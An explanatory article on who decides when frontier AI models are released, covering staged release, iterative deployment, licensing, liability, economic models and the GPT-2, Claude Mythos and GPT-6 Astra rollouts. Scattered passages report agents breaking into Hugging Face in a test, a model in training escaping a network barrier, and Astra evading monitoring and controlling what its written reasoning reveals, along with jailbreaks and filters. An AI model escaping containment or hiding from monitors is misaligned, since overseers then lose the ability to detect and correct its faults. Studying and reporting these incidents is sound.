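# Who decides when an AI product is released: rapid release, government review and public input

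## How AI products are released and who decides

An artificial intelligence company releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the company. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the company has adjusted through training until the system can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Most people use the model through a product, such as a chat application, while the file stays on the company's servers.

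AI companies have usually decided alone when a product is ready for the public, and they have tended to release quickly and correct faults afterwards. In 2026 the United States government took a direct part in these decisions for the first time. People disagree about who should decide on a release and how long the decision should take. The dispute centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time.

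### From a closed model to open weights

Developers can release an AI system to different degrees. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 by how much of each one outsiders could access. At the closed end, only the developer can use the system. The levels in between are staged release, use through a simple hosted page, use through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which a customer's software calls the model), and download. At the open end, the developer publishes everything, including training data and code. Each step towards openness lets more people study the system and gives the developer less control over what they do with it.

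Staged release does not quite fit on that scale because it is a way of moving between levels. For the products of 2026, it is easier to think of release as five steps and to ask what the company can still undo at each one.

The first is internal deployment, in which a company uses a model it has built before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The company can still retrain, restrict or delete the model without customers noticing, but it cannot undo what the model has already done to others. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributed several of its later controls to that incident.

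In a limited preview, only chosen partners may use the model. The company can close their accounts and end the preview, so it can reverse nearly everything unless something leaks. Solaiman lists several ways this can happen, such as partners sharing screens, lending passwords, or passing on the weights if they have them. Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days and the company lost control of the timetable.

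A paid interface opens the model to any business or programmer who signs up. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the provider can identify these users, limit how much they use the model, watch for abuse and block them at any time. The provider can also replace the model with another version without notice, which can cause problems for customers who have built a business on the old one.

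A company that releases a consumer product such as ChatGPT keeps the same technical powers, but more people can use the product, and they need less skill. A well-designed chat window lets laypeople do technical work, including, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, those with bad intentions. The company can withdraw a feature overnight, but by then millions of people may depend on it.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them. It can ask hosting sites to remove the file, which slows further spread, but copies remain on private machines where the developer cannot see them. The owners of those copies can remove the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a model from helping with harmful requests).

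Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access because a published model file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. They estimate that running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B at home in early 2025 required at least $200,000 worth of processors, and $300,000 at full precision. That expense is a barrier to a lone wrongdoer, but probably not a lasting one, because small models that DeepSeek had trained from its R1 system already ran on a personal computer.

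Whether a company has released a model is often too simple a question, because one model can also be at two stages of release at once. In 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, came without the relevant safeguards.

### The course of one release

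OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company had slowed the release to add safety tests. The release otherwise followed the usual order.

Only the company can halt training, since outsiders seldom know what a training run contains. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and delayed a larger run for Astra's successors until 28 August. On 20 September, another model in training got past a network barrier and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

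OpenAI measured Astra against its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of rules about capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

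In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that OpenAI had paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical. It wrote that in expert-led trials, Astra had chained together unknown flaws in a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer.

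OpenAI separately tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past them. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Both percentages are the company's own figures, from tests it designed.

The time this takes varies a good deal. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*.

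**Outside testers.** OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity skills before release. This is a form of pre-release review, in which an outside body examines a model before release and may or may not have the power to stop it. In this case the testers did not have that power. An invited tester can report a fault, but the company decides what to do about it.

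A **system card** is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch, so the public received the full evidence together with the product. On 22 September, 19 days after launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. Earlier that month, it had updated the section on the model's behaviour to caution that a lack of failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

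System cards also contain arguments. Part of the argument in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is that the new model is no more capable overall than one already in general use.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It may recommend release, or ask for more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI says its leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, it gave the committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until a safety concern is dealt with.

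Anthropic has a comparable chain. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counts four parties that can each veto a big advance in capability: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors.

All of these people work for the company or hold a formal role in its governance. OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured its own model against it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It was also rewriting the rules at the time, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does sometimes decide against a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it confirmed that it had held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The same document calls for a safety review before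 a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is made available outside the company. It says the advisory group "may" review the results, so it is unclear whether every decision reaches the group.

At launch, the company decides which users get which capabilities. The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing a demonstration attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got the fuller capabilities first, and a wider group of defenders was to get them later.

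**Monitoring.** Software checks Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user can then review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The system card describes a more serious limitation. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to, and it was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. This could make faults harder to detect and correct after release, although OpenAI had not seen it lead to worse conduct overall.

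A **patch** is a change made to a product after release to correct a fault. Restoring an earlier version also counts. If the product runs on the company's own servers, a patch can reach every user at once. This decision is also the company's, unless a court or a government forces it to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of timing such decisions is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument, which is roughly that society can control a technology early on but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. The writer Evgeny Morozov quoted Collingridge's shorter version, "When change is easy, the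 need for it cannot be foreseen," in his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

Many of a technology's effects become known late because they appear only once large numbers of people use it and adapt to it. The technology also becomes harder to control, because those same people and the firms that serve them acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason this interest is so strong: the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone.

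The dilemma is only a tendency, and according to the same article, regulators have done better since the 1970s than Collingridge expected. His main examples were nuclear power, pollution and the car. Regulators have since done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant, and where a few competent operators run the dangerous equipment and can build in precautions. Regulation is harder when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI looks hard to regulate for both reasons. It helps that few companies can build a frontier model, but regulators lose that advantage for any model whose developer publishes its weights.

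Collingridge still thought control was possible. Since nobody can foresee every error, he wanted decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling stress that he proposed much else, including keeping several technical options open and making systems less sensitive to mistakes.

Each time a company widens access to a model, it learns more about the model but can undo less. If the product is hosted, the company can change the software in an afternoon, however many people use it. But the change can still be expensive if customers have come to rely on the product and the company's revenue depends on them.

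### Four views of who should decide

The four main views deal with the dilemma differently. Some companies accept that they will learn mostly from use, so they practise iterative deployment, releasing successive versions early and using what happens to correct the next. Others prefer staged release, in which they widen access in steps and decide at each step whether to continue, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. A third group wants government to gather the knowledge before release, while control is still easy. The strictest form of this is licensing, which makes release unlawful until an authority permits it. The fourth view is that the people who will live with the results should have a say in which risks are worth taking.

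The four views can overlap. A company may stage its release and also invite government testers, and all four are compatible with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm a product has caused.

| View | Who decides | What comes before general release | Questions on which it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early, correct afterwards | The company | The company's own tests | Do corrections arrive before serious harm does? |
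| Stage release by risk | The company, afresh at each step | A limited preview, then wider access if the results allow | Does a company keep to its stages when a rival is about to launch? |
| Government reviews first | A public authority, if it has the power to refuse | An outside examination, or a licence | Can officials judge a model fairly and in time? What has the approval of drugs and aircraft achieved? |
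| The public has a say | The people affected, or their representatives, at least in part | A hearing, a vote or a consultation | Have hearings on other technologies changed decisions, and how much delay did they cost? |

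## The case for releasing early and correcting afterwards

The case for early release is that a company learns what is wrong with a model mainly by letting people use it, and that the company should not need anyone's permission to release it.

Some people accept only one of these claims. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that it learns from release, but that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*).

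### Iterative deployment

The policy goes back to OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company did not trust plans made in advance. It wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them, rather than leave people only "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one.

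Testing before release is limited because testers look for the problems they can think of. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said it could not predict all the ways people would use its technology for good or abuse it. It kept its most capable models on its own servers, where staff could see how people actually misused them and respond.

The late effects behind the Collingridge dilemma are even harder to test for. The economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial but has much broader effects once everyone uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that laboratory tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. A trial in schools might show that AI makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the personal tuition it could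 give them over several years.

OpenAI also thinks society needs a gradual transition, so that people and institutions have time to see what AI does, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. It believes people who have used its tools have contributed more to the debate about AI than they could have without that experience.

On this view, keeping models private is also risky, because the company would probably go on improving them and the public would eventually meet several years of progress at once. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains how the company came to this position. When it held back GPT-2, it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they needed. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which "deployment aids rather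 than opposes safety" because a company can study the current system in use to make the next one safe.

A company that kept its best models to itself would hold a good deal of power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if many people share that power.

Much of the case for early release depends on whether successive models are alike. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not do at all, years of experience with those predecessors may reveal very little about it. OpenAI partly accepts this point, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

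Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different complaint about the 2025 statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own history and said the new wording favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is seldom available before release, especially if it comes mainly from use.

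OpenAI has always allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release began to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it listed options for that situation, such as limiting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools the model had developed but not the model itself. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* sets a firmer limit, saying that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it.

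Early release has also become riskier. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI explained that its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon. A company can reasonably release a model and correct mistakes afterwards when the model can't cause severe harm. OpenAI could no longer assume this about GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

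OpenAI's latest full defence of the policy is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Staff had been using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable when the outcome is not. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

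This is OpenAI's own account, but it is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI learned this from a small, closely watched group inside the company, so the evidence supports limited use before wider access more clearly than it supports early release to the public.

By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounded less confident that companies could manage the risks by learning as they went. *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website that Fortune (2026) attributes to him, said the time called for "extreme caution". He wrote that the company would withhold further scaling if necessary, but that "broader interventions" were also required.

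### Release without permission

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has spent more than three decades arguing that people should be able to create new things without prior approval, a policy he calls permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes the opposite policy, the precautionary principle, as the "mother, may I" approach.

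Thierer (2023) objects in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* that a precautionary rule treats a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, a standard people generally consider unfair when applied to a person. He also thinks that officials who imagine the worst case tend to forget the benefits lost by preventing everything else. If a regulator blocks a useful product, the people who would have benefited never find out.

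Thierer's main evidence is the history of American communications. In the 1950s, the policies of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) prevented DuMont from building a national television network, and viewers waited about 30 years for a fourth network, Fox. In 1959, people laughed when an economist told the FCC that it should auction the radio spectrum, and the commission did not hold such auctions until the 1990s. Computing had no equivalent authority, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could launch products without asking for permission. By 2021, the digital economy accounted for 10.3% of American output and 8 million jobs.

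This comparison suggests that the absence of licensing contributed to the growth, but it can't show how much, because computing and broadcasting differ in many other ways. Congress also passed a law, Section 230, that protected online companies from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and Thierer himself gives that law much of the credit.

He fears that mandatory AI audits would grow the way American environmental reviews did. Those reviews began as documents of a few pages, but now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Astra may well pose such a threat.

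*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, also cautions against early lawmaking. It accepts that new law is sometimes sensible but argues that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose proposals to let only licensed companies build the most advanced AI models, because they think licensing would fail. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that a developer with bad intentions could ignore the rule, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller runs, and would need unprecedented cooperation from other countries.

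Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which was trained on 384 processors in 60 days. They put the cost at less than $1 million, but the hourly prices they cite give a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million before bulk discounts. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

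They also expect it to concentrate the industry. If thousands of apps use the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applications with the same model, a candidate may be rejected by all of them. The few licensed companies would have more influence over what speech is acceptable, and over the regulators who are supposed to control them.

These two arguments are in some tension, because an unenforceable rule would not keep competitors out. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that it would stop honest small companies and miss the dishonest ones. That is possible, but their case is weaker against a licence for release than against a licence for training, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a product it sells to the public. A delay of a few years may also be worth having if people use the time to repair software that a dangerous model could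 attack.

Some American lawyers object to licensing on constitutional grounds because they regard software as a form of expression. If they are right, making a developer get a licence before publishing a model is like making an author get one before printing a book. American courts are generally more hostile to prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before it happens, than to punishment afterwards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel accepted a version of this argument in 1999 against export rules that required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

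Broadcasting shows what worries these lawyers. Thierer recounts that a station could lose its licence for words that a newspaper was free to print, and that FCC officials used vague threats to influence programmes. An official with the power to refuse an AI licence could similarly pressure a company over what its chatbot says about politics.

But no person wrote the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a regulator worried about hacking cares about what the software can do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect algorithms and their outputs, but that this "does not foreclose regulation". The government would also have to follow administrative law and define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. The free speech argument is probably stronger for open weights, which a developer publishes, than for a service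 it sells by subscription.

### Liability, recall and prosecution

Opponents of licensing generally want companies to face legal consequences for a bad release after harm has occurred. Suppose an AI system writes faulty code for a small business, and thieves use the flaw to empty its accounts. The business can sue the developer under its contract or product liability law. If it wins, the developer has to pay, and other developers have a reason to test more carefully. Consumer protection agencies can take action if the developer deceived its customers, and prosecutors can charge the thieves.

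Thierer points out that the American agencies for road safety, food and drugs, and consumer products can already order recalls, and he thinks they could use this power to address many defects in AI and robots.

A court has an advantage over a licensing official because it judges what has happened and doesn't have to guess. Companies whose products cause no harm also avoid the cost of a review. But liability can also discourage innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

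Lawsuits and recalls cannot correct every harm after release. A victim who sues has to show which model was involved and that it caused the damage, which may take years, as the families now suing over chatbots could find. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers could bankrupt almost any company, and damages beyond what a company can pay give it no further reason to take care. OpenAI could roll back an update to GPT-4o because it hosted the model, but a developer cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded.

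Officials also need to hear about harms before they can act on them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends outside audits under government supervision and adverse-event reporting, in which the government receives reports of problems with a product. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff or expertise.

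Thierer is not entirely consistent about liability. He proposes that courts take the place of prior permission, but he also praises the immunity that Section 230 gave internet companies and warns that AI rules could expose developers to "ex-post liability threats". A company that needs no permission to release a product and faces little liability for the harm it causes has much less reason to be careful.

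### When releasing now beats waiting

It is possible to write the choice between releasing now and waiting as a simple rule. Releasing now is better than waiting T months when

B × T + V > p × H

If a company delays a release by T months, people lose B × T + V, where B is the product's benefit per month and V is the value of what the company can learn only from use. The risk of releasing early depends on p, the chance that the product has a fault that the extra months would catch, and H, the harm that fault would do before someone fixed it.

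The two cases below use invented numbers that differ only in H. The company can correct the hosted assistant within days. It cannot recall the open-weights model, so the harm continues for as long as people misuse their copies.

| | Hosted assistant | Open-weights model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit (B) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Months of waiting (T) | 3 | 3 |
| Value of learning from use (V) | $10 million | $10 million |
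| Chance of a fault that waiting would catch (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Harm before it is fixed (H) | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Loss from waiting (B × T + V) | $70 million | $70 million |
| Expected harm avoided (p × H) | $20 million | $500 million |
| Better choice | Release now | Wait |

The company should release the hosted assistant unless the chance of such a fault is above 35%, but it should hold back the open model if the chance is above 1.4%. Leaving V aside, one more month of testing costs $20 million in either case. The month is worth that if it has at least a 10% chance of catching a fault in the assistant, or at least a 0.4% chance of catching one in the open model.

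People who favour early release think p is usually small and V is usually large. A fault that testers would never have found does the same damage whether the product comes out in March or in June, so it is no reason to wait. Likewise, V should include only what the company would learn too late, or not at all, if it waited.

The rule is less useful when nobody can estimate H, as is often the case with a new capability. It also lets one person's gain offset another person's loss. A company that makes the calculation privately may count its revenue as the benefit and include only the harm it expects to pay for.

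### Two models of learning

Economists have modeled the same trade-off formally. Their models cover how quickly a whole economy should adopt AI, a broader question than when one company should release a product, but they show which assumptions matter.

In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that switched cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one:

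dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. The equation does not include the number of industries that have switched, so people learn at the same speed whether they use the technology or not. Early adoption therefore exposes them to danger without helping them learn faster.

An industry should switch to the new technology when its gain today is greater than μ × λ × η × L, where η is the chance that it could not switch back and L is what it would then lose. The argument for delay comes from irreversibility, because if every industry could switch back, η would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

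Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% initial chance of disaster. Half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what an industry produces. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster progress calls for faster adoption. The economists say readers should treat these results with caution.

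Gans instead assumes that people can discover a harm from AI only if someone is using it. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so with full adoption everyone knows by the second period whether AI is harmful.

Suppose people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Let b be the benefit in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and β the weight people give to the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile when

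b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which people get only if AI turns out to be harmless. If b = 1, d = 3, β = 0.9 and μ = 0.4, the expected loss in the first period is 0.2, but the second period is worth 0.54, so adopting AI makes sense despite the initial expected loss. The chance to learn raises the probability of harm above which people should refuse AI from 33% to about 49%. According to the summary of *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

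Gans gets a more mixed result if people cannot stop using AI once they have started. Those who expect AI to be beneficial overall should then adopt it more slowly than they would if there were nothing to learn. Those who expect it to be harmful may still want to adopt it a little, to find out whether they are right. If people can learn in a laboratory instead, the chance to learn is no reason to adopt AI faster in any of these cases.

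Neither model fits every AI product. Gans's assumptions fit a hosted chatbot better, because its effects depend on how people behave, such as whether students stop doing their own work. Acemoglu and Lensman's are better suited to an open-weights system with a dangerous ability that experts can measure before release, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills.

The economists also disagree less than one would expect from their models. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn, which might justify experiments in a few industries. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

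Both models are about what would be best for society, but companies have different incentives. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the rest of the expected damage would correct this. Liability could have much the same effect, but only if companies expected to pay for all the harm they caused.

### Users as test subjects

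If a company learns from use, its users bear some of the risk, and most of them never agreed to take part in an experiment. A medical researcher would have to explain the risks and get their consent, whereas chatbot users have usually just accepted the terms of service. People who have never used the product may also be harmed, for example if a fraudster uses an AI system to take their money.

Supporters of early release argue that no laboratory can find every fault, so the first users will meet some of them whenever the product is released, and after a long delay the model may be more powerful. OpenAI says it reduces the risk by adding safeguards and widening access gradually. Delay also affects people who didn't agree to it, including those the product would have helped, a problem familiar to drug regulators.

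This is a reasonable answer for an adult who knows the product is new, can easily use something else, and is likely to suffer only faults that the company can correct. It is less convincing for children. In 2023, OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 with a parent's approval, and was still looking into how to verify this. It is hardly an answer for people who are harmed by someone else's use. They may get none of the benefit, and although a court can award them compensation, they had no say in taking the risk.

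OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops. Companies can also learn some things from trials whose participants know they are taking part. The faults OpenAI described in July 2026 came to light among its own staff, whom it could inform and monitor much more closely than the public.

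## The case for developers staging release by risk

A company can learn from how people use a model before releasing it to everyone. Supporters of staged release want the developer to decide when to begin each stage, based on evidence from the one before. They argue that the developer knows the model best because its staff trained it and can see how people use it.

In the rule for releasing now or waiting, V is the value of learning from use and H is the harm from a fault. Developers stage a release to gain most of V while keeping H small. If a fault in the hosted assistant does harm in proportion to the number of users, a preview for 1% of them reduces that harm from $200 million to $2 million. Staging works less well for a dangerous ability, because one malicious user can do enormous damage, so the company has to think more about whom it admits than about how many. But if it admits only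 careful partners, it learns little about what careless or malicious people would do.

### GPT-2

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so the company released the smallest one first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a release in four stages over nine months.

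| Month in 2019 | Size of the version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The first announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people and software recognise machine writing |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials. OpenAI also partnered with four research groups to study the model. The Middlebury Institute group looked at how terrorists and extremists could use it, and the Cornell University group studied how easily its text misled people. The University of Texas at Austin group worked on detecting the model's text, and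 the University of Oregon group studied its biases.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse on public forums. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. The Cornell group reported that each increase in the model's size did less than the last to make its text harder to tell from a person's. OpenAI became confident enough to release the two largest versions, although it acknowledged that it could not easily observe state-backed groups.

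These findings may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. Outsiders were also building similar models. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI accepted that withholding the largest version would no longer keep the technology from determined people.

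Some researchers complained that the staged release was a publicity exercise, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good it is. OpenAI's findings from the forums can't show its motives. But Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the first announcement had done some harm by prompting the talk of misuse.

### Structured access

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage of its release, so it could not reverse any stage. It kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and approved both the users and the applications they built. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane cites this as an early example of a general method, in which the developer lets people use a system's capabilities without giving them enough access to copy or alter it.

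Shevlane illustrates the need for this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built and found was often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code, which it needs to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could do anything with it. The researchers had no way to allow only the good uses.

With a hosted system, the developer can control use more precisely. To prevent a language model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could leave medical text out of the training data, or vet users and refuse those who want it for diagnosis. But neither measure lasts if users can retrain the model, so the developer also has to keep the weights secure. Similarly, laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen each order, because someone could use the DNA to make a biological weapon.

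The main attraction of staged release is that a company can withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe, provided it notices the problem in time. A Westword article by a computer scientist describes an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic, which suspected the Chinese government of sponsoring the hackers, banned their accounts, but they had already succeeded in a small number of cases.

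### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic applied this method to a much more dangerous model. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. Criminals with the same model could have found them too. Anthropic postponed general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure. Westword reports that the aim was to let them fix the vulnerabilities first.

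This head start is useful only until somebody else builds a comparable model, and security experts feared that researchers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea might soon do so. Anthropic couldn't know, then, how long the preview could safely last. It didn't fully control the timing either, because the White House objected when the company tried to admit more organisations.

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks some high-risk requests that Mythos 5 can answer for trusted partners. This lets the public use most of the model's abilities without waiting until the most dangerous ones are safe to share.

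Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. Anyone who gets past them with a jailbreak has something close to Mythos 5. The Westword article cites 2025 research that found filters added to an existing model are unreliable. Because Anthropic hosts both versions, it can improve the filters and close accounts. The United States government could also intervene, as it did when it suspended Fable 5.

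### The staging of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners, which it said the government had requested. It later admitted users to GPT-6 Astra in groups and gave most of them a restricted version.

The restrictions followed from the Critical rating in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gives two conditions, either of which is enough for that rating:

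- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI assessed Astra with automated tests and expert judgment. On 3 September, it gave the model to customers in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security organisations. It planned to admit a select group of other customers next, and then subscribers to its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Many subscribers were annoyed at the wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that within hours, Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" and promised wider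 access quickly.

That promise is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence from one stage decides when the next begins. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI left about three months between the versions of GPT-2. A company can find technical faults and obvious abuse in a few days, but probably not much else.

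OpenAI was more patient in releasing Astra's hacking abilities. In August it had divided Daybreak into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, without some of the filters that restrict ordinary users. Daybreak Red also offers models trained for cybersecurity, which help with building and testing attacks. OpenAI restricted a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, further. In November, it released the model first to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

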